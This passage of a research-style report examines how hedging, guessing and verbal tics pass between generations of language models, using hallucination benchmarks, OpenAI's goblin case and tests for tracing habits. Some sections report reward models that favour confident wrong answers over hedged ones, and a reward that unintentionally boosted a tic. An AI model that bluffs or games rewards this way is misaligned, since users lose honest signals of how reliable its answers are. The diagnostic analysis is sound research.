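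*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) found a similar pattern in larger models. Model collapse is the loss of variety and quality that can occur when models train repeatedly on their own outputs. The researchers ran LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B through ten generations, each time fine-tuning the same base model on 50,000 passages from the previous generation. English sentence constructions that started in the rarest quarter kept 32% of their original diversity, while those in the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context and the speaker's purpose, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for those that depend only on grammar.

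Hedging also depends on context, because whether "probably" is appropriate depends on what the speaker knows. This is a reason to expect hedging to be vulnerable, but Guo and colleagues don't report results for hedges. They did find that the changes came sooner when each generation used a tenth as much text, which agrees with the two-habit chain.

The settings used to generate text can steadily push a habit in one direction. Guo and colleagues usually sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Suppose a model gives "I think it's" a 20% chance of starting an answer and "It's" an 80% chance. At this temperature, it will write the hedge 15% of the time. If each student copies the rate it sees exactly and is sampled at the same temperature, hedging will fall to 1.4% in five generations. But on questions where the first model hedges 80% of the time, the same setting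 will raise the rate to 98.6%. This drift can happen even if every generation restarts from the same base model.

To test filtering, the researchers measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, this score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70% of the passages made almost no difference, with a final score of 0.33, but keeping the best 70%, as judged by a larger model, gave a final score of 0.48. Riis reached a compatible mathematical result, that complex structure can persist if the selection rewards quality, but not if it only reflects what is already common.

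The filter in this experiment favored passages that were coherent, could be summarized faithfully and gave clear answers to questions. It didn't check whether their confidence was justified, so its success with sentence structure doesn't mean it would preserve hedges, and it might even remove them. In the EMBER tests, hedges roughly halved the share of correct answers that Llama 3 8B accepted. If a developer used a judge with this bias to filter each generation's text, and students copied what was left, hedging would fall from 20% to 11% in one generation and 3% in three. Restarting from the original weights wouldn't prevent this, because each generation would still learn from text with fewer hedges.

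The habits in fresh human text don't depend on the previous model, so adding such text weakens inheritance and pulls the series toward human habits. In the two-habit chain, suppose each learner sees one answer, which comes from a person half the time, and people hedge 40% of their answers. The predecessor's influence is then multiplied by 0.14 at each step instead of 0.28, and the share of hedging models settles at 35% instead of 30%.

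*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), a study of confidence in models that train on their own outputs, cites evidence that adding synthetic text to real data, instead of replacing the real data, prevents collapse. It also cites conflicting results on selecting text by the model's own confidence. One is a proof that this prevents collapse, but in a later study it hastened collapse when the selected text was biased. Even where human text prevents collapse, it may not preserve calibration, because people's hedges reflect their own knowledge rather than the model's.

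### What follows for hedging

Neither Roe and colleagues nor Vo and colleagues measured hedging or calibration, and the studies of collapse and drift tracked words and sentence structure. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* comes closer. It uses the entropy of a well-calibrated starting model as a reference point for later models, but entropy doesn't measure stated confidence.

Two of the seven traits, hopelessness and pessimism about Nvidia, resemble hedging in some respects. The hopeless models doubted themselves, with answers such as "Even a coin flip would be more reliable than me." In some settings their scores rose from near zero to between 83 and 99, while in neighboring settings the trait disappeared. The amplified models ended up repeating apologies or the user's question, which isn't a useful admission of ignorance. Pessimism about Nvidia accounted for five of the 12 amplifications in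 document training. The judge also gave credit for general caution on this trait, because the narrower belief seemed unlikely to survive many cycles, but a model can advise someone to be careful with money without being unsure of any fact.

Other studies measured the wording of certainty directly, using chains in which no models were trained. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), models paraphrased texts repeatedly, and some hedges gradually became firm claims. A medical report that "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became a statement that they "may be present" and then that they "are present". *Lost Before Translation* (2026) found that the variance in expressed certainty fell by 98.5% as models passed texts along, so texts that began with very different levels of confidence ended up expressing almost the same level. That resembles convergence on a shared prior,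 though the same models did the rewriting throughout.

These results matter because developers train models on web pages that other models have rewritten, as the Olmo team did with pages on mathematics. A successor could learn the more confident version of a claim without being trained on the hedged original. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that miscalibrated models create this kind of feedback loop by narrowing the text available to later models. That remains an argument, since no experiment covered here has tracked a hedge from a rewritten page through several rounds of training.

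The untrained Qwen model never named an owl, so a love of owls could only fade toward zero, but ordinary models already hedge to some extent. If a developer restarts from the same base each time and applies no strong selection, an unusual rate of hedging should drift up or down toward whatever rate that base and its training favor.

If the developer instead keeps training the same weights on preferences, whether hedging grows or fades depends on the raters. The older preference data would reduce hedging, while judges like the ones that preferred "appears to" in image descriptions would increase it. Roe and colleagues say developers should watch for excessive hedging in this kind of training, because human graders may rate it highly.

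A steady rate of hedging could also hide a loss of calibration. Suppose a model can't answer 20 of 100 questions and hedges on exactly those 20. Its successor also can't answer 20, and it might still hedge 20 times, but if it copied the wording without learning when to use it, only about four of those hedges would fall on questions it can't answer. The number of hedges would be the same, but users could no longer use them to judge which answers were less reliable.

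## What successive commercial models show

Commercial model series show what happened when companies replaced one generation with the next, but outsiders rarely know what carried over from the old model to the new one. Experiments with chains of small models can show how a habit might last across generations.

The best public record of guessing comes from AA-Omniscience, the factual test with the coal coke question. Jackson and colleagues announced it in November 2025, and Artificial Analysis has since tested many new models on it. The table gives hallucination rates for four companies' models. The firm revised the questions in October 2026, so the table has separate columns for results on the old and new sets. The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers.

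| Company | Model | Result published | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nov. 2025 | 88% | – |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Nov. 2025 | 88% | – |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Nov. 2025 | 88% | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb. 2026 | 50% | – |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Sept.–Oct. 2026 | 15% | 4% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Oct. 2026 | – | 11% |
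| OpenAI | GPT-5 (high) | Nov. 2025 | 81% | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | Nov. 2025 | below 64% | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Apr. 2026 | about 86% | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Sept. 2026 | 92% | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (max) | Sept.–Oct. 2026 | 51% | 50% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | Sept. 2026 | 54% | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | Nov. 2026 | – | 59% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | Nov. 2025 | 48% | – |
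| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Nov. 2025 | 48% | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Nov. 2025 | 26% | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Oct. 2026 | – | 50% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Late 2026 | – | about 57% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | Nov. 2025 | 64% | – |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | Apr. 2026 | 22% | – |

The rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from other published results. The test's net score, s, is the percentage of right answers, c, minus the percentage of wrong ones, so

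$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{c - s}{100 - c}$$

GPT-5.5 got 57% of questions right and had a net score (percent right minus percent wrong) of 20, so it answered 37% wrong, which is 86% of the questions it didn't get right. Fable 5.2 got 79% right and scored 67, so it answered 12% wrong, or 57% of those it didn't get right. Because the published figures are rounded, GPT-5.5's 86% could be about 3 points too high or too low, and Fable's 57% about 6.

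GPT-5.1's rate was below Grok 4's 64%, although reports conflict and some give it the 81% that belongs to GPT-5. According to Jackson and colleagues' announcement, GPT-5.1 had a higher net score than Grok 4 but fewer right answers. It must therefore have given fewer wrong answers, even though there were more questions it didn't get right. The same announcement gives Claude Haiku 4.5 both 26% and 28%, but only 26% is consistent with its claim that Haiku's rate is less than a third of GPT-5's.

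### Why some of these rates can't be compared

The revised test has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed 600 questions it had made public and others that had become too easy, corrected ones that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

Two models in the table have results on both the old and new versions. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%, while Gemini 4 Argon's fell from 15% to 4%, so no single adjustment would convert old rates into new ones. The corrected questions may be part of the reason. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is counted as an error. A model that rarely guesses has few other errors, so a few bad questions could make up a large share of its total.

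Effort settings also affect hallucination rates, at least for some models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on medium effort and 11% on high. The headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, but on high effort its rate was higher than Argon's. For Claude Fable 5.2, the accuracy and net scores imply rates of 57% to 59% on its three highest effort settings, with no clear difference between them.

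The companies don't offer the same settings, either. The highest available for Argon was "high", while OpenAI's results come from "max". Google has since added a higher level, "xhigh", which it also offers on Gemini 4 Neon (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

The models' rates are also hard to compare because each covers only the questions that model failed to answer correctly. When a new generation learns more facts, the questions it still misses are probably harder than the ones its predecessor missed. Its rate could then change even if it handled each kind of question as before.

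Small differences can also appear between versions released days apart. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after a week. The newer version's rate was 54%, down from 60%, and its share of correct answers was 8 points higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). A gap of 6 points between two generations is therefore weak evidence about whether one inherited a habit from the other.

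### Gemini's plateau and its sudden end

The three Gemini models at 88% differed widely in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered fewer questions correctly than Grok 4, which scored 39%. Gemini 3 Pro beat Grok 4 by 14 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Accuracy therefore rose by at least 14 points between the two Gemini models, while the tendency to guess on the remaining questions stayed the same. Gemini 3 Pro gave fewer wrong answers overall only because it answered more questions correctly.

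Inheritance would produce a plateau like this if Google reused whatever carried the habit, and relearning would produce it equally well if Google kept scoring answers the same way. The rate itself isn't distinctive enough to favor either explanation. A model with a rate of 88% almost always guesses, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol guessed even more often, at 92%. If most models guess nearly all the time unless somebody trains them not to, three similar rates in one family need no special explanation.

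The plateau ended with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 88% to 50% while accuracy stayed about the same. Since both models were also tested on the same questions, this is the cleanest comparison in the table. Out of 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 40 wrong answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 24.

Google doesn't seem to have explained the drop publicly. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Google disclosed few details about how it made Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new model's documentation refers readers to Gemini 3 Pro's. Both models have a January 2025 knowledge cutoff, which would fit a shared base model with different later training, but two separate base models could have the same cutoff.

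If the models do share a base, the pretrained weights didn't make the habit of guessing permanent, because later training removed much of it within about three months. That would count against a strong version of the case for shared weights, but not against the other routes. Google might have replaced a reward model that favored guesses, filtered out text from older models or hired raters with different tastes. Or it might have changed none of these and started penalizing wrong answers, as the relearning explanation would suggest. New training examples in which the model says "I don't know" could also have lowered the rate, whatever had caused the guessing.

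The timing gives some support to an explanation based on incentives. The press had already covered Gemini 3 Pro's 88% by the time Google released the model's successor. Jackson and colleagues' page for the test shows that by April 2026 AA-Omniscience was also part of the Intelligence Index, the firm's overall ranking of models, so a company that wanted to rank highly had a reason to discourage guessing.

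The current version of the index makes it possible to work out how strong that reason is. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the other 40. If it guesses on one of those 40 and is right, its accuracy rises by one point, which adds 0.1 to its index score. If it is wrong, its hallucination rate rises from zero to 1/40, which costs 0.125. With probability p of being right, guessing pays only if

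$$0.1\,p > 0.125\,(1-p)$$

or p above about 56%.

GPT-5.5 appeared when the ranking already included the test, yet its rate was still about 86%, so this incentive isn't decisive. Public rankings may influence developers, but training uses different scores, which companies rarely publish.

Gemini 4 Argon went further in September. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a 15% hallucination rate on the old questions and 50% accuracy, 5 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. For every 100 questions, Argon gave about 15 fewer wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones than Gemini 3.1 Pro. If both models knew the same amount, about a quarter of the additional answers Argon withheld would have been right. Withholding them makes sense under the ranking's current weights but would be a mistake on a test that counts only right answers.

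The decline didn't continue. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of 4% for Argon and 11% for Carbon on the new questions, both on high effort. Carbon got 58% of the questions right, compared with Argon's 48%, but gave only about 3 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Its rate was still far below the 50% of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Other families

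The guessing rate of OpenAI's models has both fallen and risen. GPT-5.1 guessed less than GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol guessed more than either. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the rate then fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Two months later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the new questions, 9 points above GPT-6 Astra.

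Guessing returned after GPT-5.1, which wouldn't happen if the habit only faded as it passed from model to model. It looks more like relearning, perhaps because OpenAI suppressed the habit without changing the incentives behind it. But GPT-5.5 could also have reused material from before GPT-5.1, and the two results may come from different effort settings. OpenAI hasn't published enough about how it trained these models to choose between the explanations.

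Other tests suggest that OpenAI had begun to reduce guessing earlier, at least in some models. On Google's FACTS test of factual accuracy, GPT-5 declined to answer more often than o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model. The difference was much larger between the small models o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, whose SimpleQA results imply hallucination rates of about 97% and 25%.

The full-size GPT-5 was less cautious than GPT-5-mini. Its results on SimpleQA without the consistency check imply a rate of about 86%, although the prompts may not have been identical. This is close to its 81% on AA-Omniscience, where the prompt told it to prefer abstaining. GPT-5 abstained more often than o3, but evidently still not often. If two models from one generation can differ this much, a comparison between generations has to use models of the same kind. Otherwise, a difference in size or training may look like a change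 over time.

Anthropic's larger models have changed less. Claude Opus 4.1 was at 48% in November 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5 was at 50% almost a year later. This is more interesting than Gemini's plateau because a rate near 50% has room to move in either direction. It might reflect inherited data or a steady policy about when Claude should answer. It might also be a coincidence, since the two results come from different questions and the table leaves out the Opus models in between. GPT-6 Astra, from a different company, also had a 50% rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 had roughly half the rate of Sonnet 4.5, which was released at about the same time.

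xAI also cut its rate sharply, from 64% for Grok 4 to 22% for Grok 4.20, and a revised version of Grok 4.20 reached 17%. Nor does a low rate require great ability. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8% on the new questions, lower than that of nearly every leading model. Large changes between neighboring generations are therefore common in three of the four families, and they suggest that a developer can change how often a model guesses without waiting for the habit to fade.

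These rates measure guessing. A hedged wrong answer still counts as wrong on AA-Omniscience, so the rates don't show whether the models became more or less likely to write "I think", or whether the confidence they expressed became more accurate.

### How goblins reached GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of a verbal tic that recurred across the company's models. Starting with GPT-5.1, they increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

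OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when it began checking for verbal tics after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

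GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and this time OpenAI linked it to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt instructed the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". It therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

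The prompt explained only part of this. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had used a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI later compared answers to the same problems with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward tended to give higher scores to the answers containing those words. OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded mentions of these creatures as one way of being playful.

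OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But as training increased mentions of goblins and gremlins with the prompt, mentions without it rose by nearly the same proportion, though they may still have been much rarer. For example, if the rate tripled from 2% to 6% of answers with the prompt, it might have tripled from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behavior.

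Fine-tuning could then pass the habit to another generation. Developers often fine-tune models on answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning. If the reward has made mentions of goblins more common, those answers contain more of them, and a model trained on the answers will mention goblins even more often. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

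OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after GPT-5.4's launch, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less. The company also removed the reward that favored the creatures and filtered them out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin mentions. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to limit the mentions.

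This is good evidence that a habit passed between generations. The ordinary incentives that encourage guessing don't reward mentioning goblins, so GPT-5.5 had no obvious reason to learn the habit independently. Given the words in its fine-tuning data, the habit most likely passed through model-written text.

The training examples that mention goblins don't prove that the tic reached GPT-5.5 only, or even mainly, through text. OpenAI doesn't report how many examples mentioned goblins, how many of those an older model had written, or how often the word would appear in ordinary fine-tuning data. It also doesn't describe a version of GPT-5.5 trained without those examples. Because training began before the company found the cause, the old reward may have affected GPT-5.5 directly. If the two models shared weights that had already been through the Nerdy training, those weights could also have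 carried the tic.

Few developers have publicly traced a habit this far. The closest case in the Olmo series is Olmo 3's wordiness, which came from its preference pairs, but the long answers in those pairs were written by Qwen models, not the previous Olmo.

Hedging and confidence could spread the way the word "goblin" did. If a developer rewarded a "Direct" personality for short, firm answers, the reward might favor leaving out "I think". The model might then leave it out under other personalities too, and its answers could become training examples for the next generation. Each step has a parallel in the goblin case, but OpenAI didn't examine hedges, and a common, useful phrase may not spread the way a rare word does.

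A drop in hedging would also be harder to notice. The word "goblin" was rare enough for a 175% rise to stand out, and employees found it funny enough to report. If a model's hedging fell from 20% of answers to 15%, few users would object, and many might prefer the answers. Searching the training data wouldn't help much either, because the evidence would be missing phrases.

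## How a developer could tell which route carried a habit

A developer that finds the same habit in two generations can investigate it in ways outsiders can't, because the developer has the old checkpoints, reward models and training data. Some tests only involve asking models questions, while others involve training new models, which costs much more, so it makes sense to narrow down the possible routes first.

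### The same questions for every generation

The easiest test is to give every generation the same questions, with the same prompts, effort settings and grading. It should measure calibration, hedging and abstention separately, and distinguish what a model knows from how willing it is to answer. The hallucination rate doesn't separate knowledge from willingness well, because it can change just from a model learning more facts.

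Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, offers a cleaner separation. Let H be the share of questions the model can't answer on which it abstains, and F the share of questions it can answer on which it abstains anyway. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means that the model is better at telling what it knows from what it doesn't, and a higher c means that it is more willing to answer.

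Suppose an old model abstains on 60% of the questions it can't answer and 10% of those it can, which gives a d′ of 1.53 and a c of 0.51. Its successor abstains on 45% and 5%, which gives a d′ of 1.52 and a c of 0.89. The successor distinguishes the questions it can't answer from those it can about as well as the old model did, but it guesses more.

A developer can sort the questions by first making the model answer all of them, then asking again and allowing it to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a similar format, with four possible answers and a fifth option for not answering. Its analysis also controlled for each question's difficulty, and a comparison of generations should do the same.

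*AgentAbstain* (2026) applied the same formulas to agents that had to decide whether to carry out a task or leave it alone. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, d′ changed little, from 1.27 to 1.32, while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer model was about as good as the older one at recognizing tasks it should leave alone, but it was more inclined to act. The values of c also clustered by company. Anthropic's models were near neutral, Google's leaned strongly toward acting, and models with public weights fell in between. These clusters could come from inheritance or from a company policy that each generation learns separately.

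The sign of a published c depends on which response the paper treats as the signal. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses acting rather than abstaining, so a positive c there means caution. The formulas give no finite value for a model that never abstains, because z(0) is minus infinity. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) avoids this by adding half a case to each count, so 0 abstentions out of 100 becomes 0.5 out of 101.

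That study was about refusals of harmful requests. According to its title, system prompts changed models' readiness to refuse more than their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If abstention works the same way, a developer could mistake the effect of a new system prompt for a new habit, or miss a habit that, like the tenth-generation preference for owls, appears only with the old prompt. The developer should therefore test each model with no system prompt, with its predecessor's prompt, and with its own.

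Other parts of the format matter too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that chat models are much more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* warns that, for models that reason before answering, measuring confidence only at the end can hide differences between training methods.

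To measure hedging, a developer needs separate questions, including some without a settled answer. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) suggests asking whether seed oils cause inflammation or what caused the Bronze Age collapse, without telling the model how certain to sound. A program then checks whether the reply contains any hedges. A language model can also extract the hedges, as in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026). But that paper's instructions exclude phrases that mention dates or historical records, so the model would probably miss "the records disagree about the year". If a developer changes how it counts hedges between generations, it may find a change in hedging that never happened.

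Running the test on every checkpoint shows when a habit appears. Huang and colleagues did this for several open models. Tülu 3 8B finished training with 852 confident errors, 13.7 times as many as its base model and 37% more than it had after preference training. In a similar comparison, researchers at Google DeepMind fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and compared them with the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The tests covered refusals, cheating and ethical dilemmas, but not calibration. The fine-tuned and released versions behaved very similarly, so most of the tested traits seem to come from pretraining and fine-tuning.

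A test like this can rule out a stage of training as the source of a habit, but it can't identify the route that carried the habit. If overconfidence appears during preference training, for example, it may have come from old preference pairs or from the training method itself.

Testing this many things also produces false alarms. Five measures on ten checkpoints under four prompts make 200 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about ten would look significant even if nothing had changed. Controlling the false discovery rate limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. In the standard procedure, a developer ranks the m results by p-value and accepts all those up to the largest k for which

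$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where q is the share of false findings it will tolerate. With 200 comparisons and q at 10%, accepting 20 findings requires the twentieth-smallest p-value to be 0.01 or less.

### Scoring pairs that differ only in a hedge

If the habit appears during preference training or reinforcement learning, the next suspect is the reward. A developer can write a right and a wrong answer to each question, add a hedge to a copy of each, and have the reward model score all four. Suppose the average scores are:

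| Answer | Plain | Hedged | Effect of the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4.0 | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| Wrong | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Only the penalty for hedging a wrong answer is a problem, because it rewards bluffing. If the audit didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, it would report only an average effect of −0.65. A good scorer that added 0.5 points for hedging a wrong answer would have the same average if 88% of the test answers were right.

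Fein and colleagues, who used this design, also separated the questions on which the scorer could identify the right answer from those on which it couldn't. When it can't, there is no good reason for it to score the confident answer higher.

They also devised a test that could show whether a reward favors a predecessor's style. For each answer y to a prompt x, they calculated how likely a given model m was to write it, compared with a panel of other models:

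$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \ne m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

Here s is the log probability of the answer divided by its length in bytes. Across 4,800 answers, the correlations between this difference and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in size, but every scorer had correlations between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative, for some models. A developer could use its previous-generation model as m. A clear positive correlation would mean that the reward tends to be higher for text resembling the predecessor's, though it wouldn't show whether hedging was part of the resemblance.

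Edited pairs of answers keep the content fixed but can sound unnatural. A developer can instead compare answers the model wrote during training, as OpenAI did for goblins, although these differ in other ways too. Neither comparison shows that the reward changed the trained model. For example, Lamparth and colleagues trained a model with a scorer known to be biased against hedging, and the model's stated confidence didn't rise.

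### Finding the training examples responsible

Searching the training data for a phrase takes little compute, but it can't find places where a hedge is missing. A developer can instead use data attribution to try to estimate how much each training example contributed to a behavior.

The classic tool is the influence function. Let φ measure the behavior, such as the model's tendency to answer without a hedge, and let L(z) be the training loss on example z. The influence of z is

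$$I(z) = -\nabla\varphi^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The gradient ∇L(z) describes how training on z changes the weights, and ∇φ describes which weight changes would strengthen the behavior. H is now the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which adjusts for some weight changes being easier than others. A positive score means giving z more weight in training should strengthen the behavior.

Influence functions often pick out training examples that merely share words with the test question. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a malicious answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The training examples ranked most influential for that answer concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. To avoid this, they measure influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents the trait, rather than on a single answer.

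They also tested cheaper methods that use the direction alone. One of them, projection difference, gives a training answer y to prompt x the score

$$v \cdot [\,a(x,y) - a(x,y')\,]$$

where v is the direction, a gives the activations and y′ is the answer the model would have written itself. This might solve the problem of missing hedges. Suppose v represents hedging, and the model's own answer, "I think it was 1847", measures 0.8 along it. If the training answer, "It was 1847", measures 0.1, the example scores −0.7, which flags it as one that teaches the model to drop a hedge. Kowal and colleagues tested malice and sycophancy, so whether this works for hedging is unknown. A direction for hedging also wouldn't show whether the hedge was justified.

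Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions, 142 with projection difference and 57 with an even simpler method that leaves out the model's own answer. At those rates, a million examples would take about 13 days, 39 hours and 16 hours, respectively. On a set of real conversations, a model trained on only the 5% of examples that the simplest method rated safest followed instructions as well as a model trained on the whole set. Its malice score was 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3 for the model trained on everything.

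The methods that took little compute became unreliable when the harmful data looked nothing like the test. Training on flawed solutions to school mathematics problems made models somewhat malicious in general, and the simplest method sometimes failed completely to find those solutions. The same problem could arise with hedging. If thousands of terse mathematics answers taught a model to sound certain about medicine, searching the training data for overconfident medical answers would miss the cause.

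Attribution can also work on preference data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied OLMo 2 7B, which began complying during preference training with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the preference pairs flagged by the attribution method and retraining the model significantly reduced this behavior.

A high influence score suggests that an example contributed to a habit, but a developer has to retrain the model to check. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimates of influence only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting the examples.

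### Testing for descent from a teacher

A developer sometimes doesn't know whose text its model learned from, particularly if it started from another company's model or bought its training data. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find out from the model's answers alone.

Their method, SCOUT, ignores what the answers say and looks at their grammar. Software labels every word with its part of speech and counts the sequences of three to five labels. Averaging the counts over many prompts gives each possible teacher a profile. For each prompt i, δᵢ(S,T) is the distance between the student's answer and teacher T's profile, calculated as 1 minus their cosine similarity. The test statistic is

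$$Z(S,T) = \frac{1}{\sigma(T)} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\delta_i(S,T) - \mu_i(T)\bigr]$$

where μᵢ(T) is the average distance from the other candidate teachers to T on the same prompt, and σ(T) is the spread of those distances. The candidate with the lowest Z is the likeliest teacher.

The adjustment matters because some models write in a style close to that of all the other models. Suppose a student's average distance is 0.30 from teacher A and 0.28 from teacher B. The other candidates average 0.45 from A, with a spread of 0.10, and 0.30 from B, with a spread of 0.05. Z is then −1.5 for A and −0.4 for B. The student is slightly closer to B, but the other candidates are also closer to B on average, so the student's closeness to A is more unusual.

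Jang and colleagues tested two small Qwen models that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, along with twelve public models that other groups had built from them. Ten of the twelve had since been through reinforcement learning or similar training, and the other two had also trained on more of R1's answers. SCOUT picked R1 out of ten candidates for all twelve, on each of four sets of prompts. It didn't pick R1 for the two Qwen base models, which had never been trained on R1's answers.

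In a separate experiment with students whose teachers were known, SCOUT identified the teacher for 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, SCOUT never identified a wrong one. Some single comparisons significantly favored a wrong teacher, but the method required the results from two sets of prompts to agree.

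The test is weakest when the candidate teachers are very similar, as two generations of models from one company could easily be. When Jang and colleagues added other models trained on R1's answers to the candidates, SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of only one of seven students, down from all seven. An existing method that also uses the student's checkpoint from before distillation still got six of the seven right. A developer would normally have that checkpoint, but the method did badly on conversation, identifying R1 for none of the twelve descendants on one set of prompts and four on the other.

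Later fine-tuning can also hide which teacher a model learned from. Jang and colleagues took 18 students and continued training each one twice, each time on 800 answers from a different new teacher. SCOUT identified the new teacher in 29 of the 36 runs after 80 answers, and in all 36 after 200. By the end of a separate set of 18 runs, it could identify the original teacher no better than chance, even with the new teacher removed from the candidates. Failing to find a teacher's signature therefore doesn't show that the developer never used that teacher's text.

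Finding a teacher model's phrase in a student's answers doesn't show that the student also picked up a habit of confidence. One of the most distinctive phrases in Llama 3 70B's mathematics answers was "I hope it is correct", which appeared in 140 of 200 answers on one set of problems. A student could copy that phrase, and SCOUT could detect it, without the student becoming any less confident in its answers. The test can show that the text route was open, but a developer would still have to compare how the two models hedge.

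### Replacing one part at a time

The most direct test is to retrain the model with one reused part replaced. Doing this with a full-size model is very expensive, so a developer would probably use small ones. Suppose it trains four versions of a small model, using old or new fine-tuning data and an old or new reward model, and finds these hallucination rates:

| | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
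| **Old data** | 80% | 50% |
| **New data** | 60% | 20% |

Replacing only the data lowers the rate by 20 points, and replacing only the reward lowers it by 30. Replacing both lowers it by 60, which is 10 more than the sum of the separate changes. The old data and the old reward each seem to preserve some of the habit when the other is replaced. The data's contribution therefore depends on the reward, and is 20 points with the old reward and 30 with the new one.

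Part of an excess like this can come from measuring in percentage points. New data multiplies the odds by 0.375, and a new reward multiplies them by 0.25. If the two acted independently on the odds scale, the combined rate would be about 27%. The actual rate is 20%, so some interaction remains.
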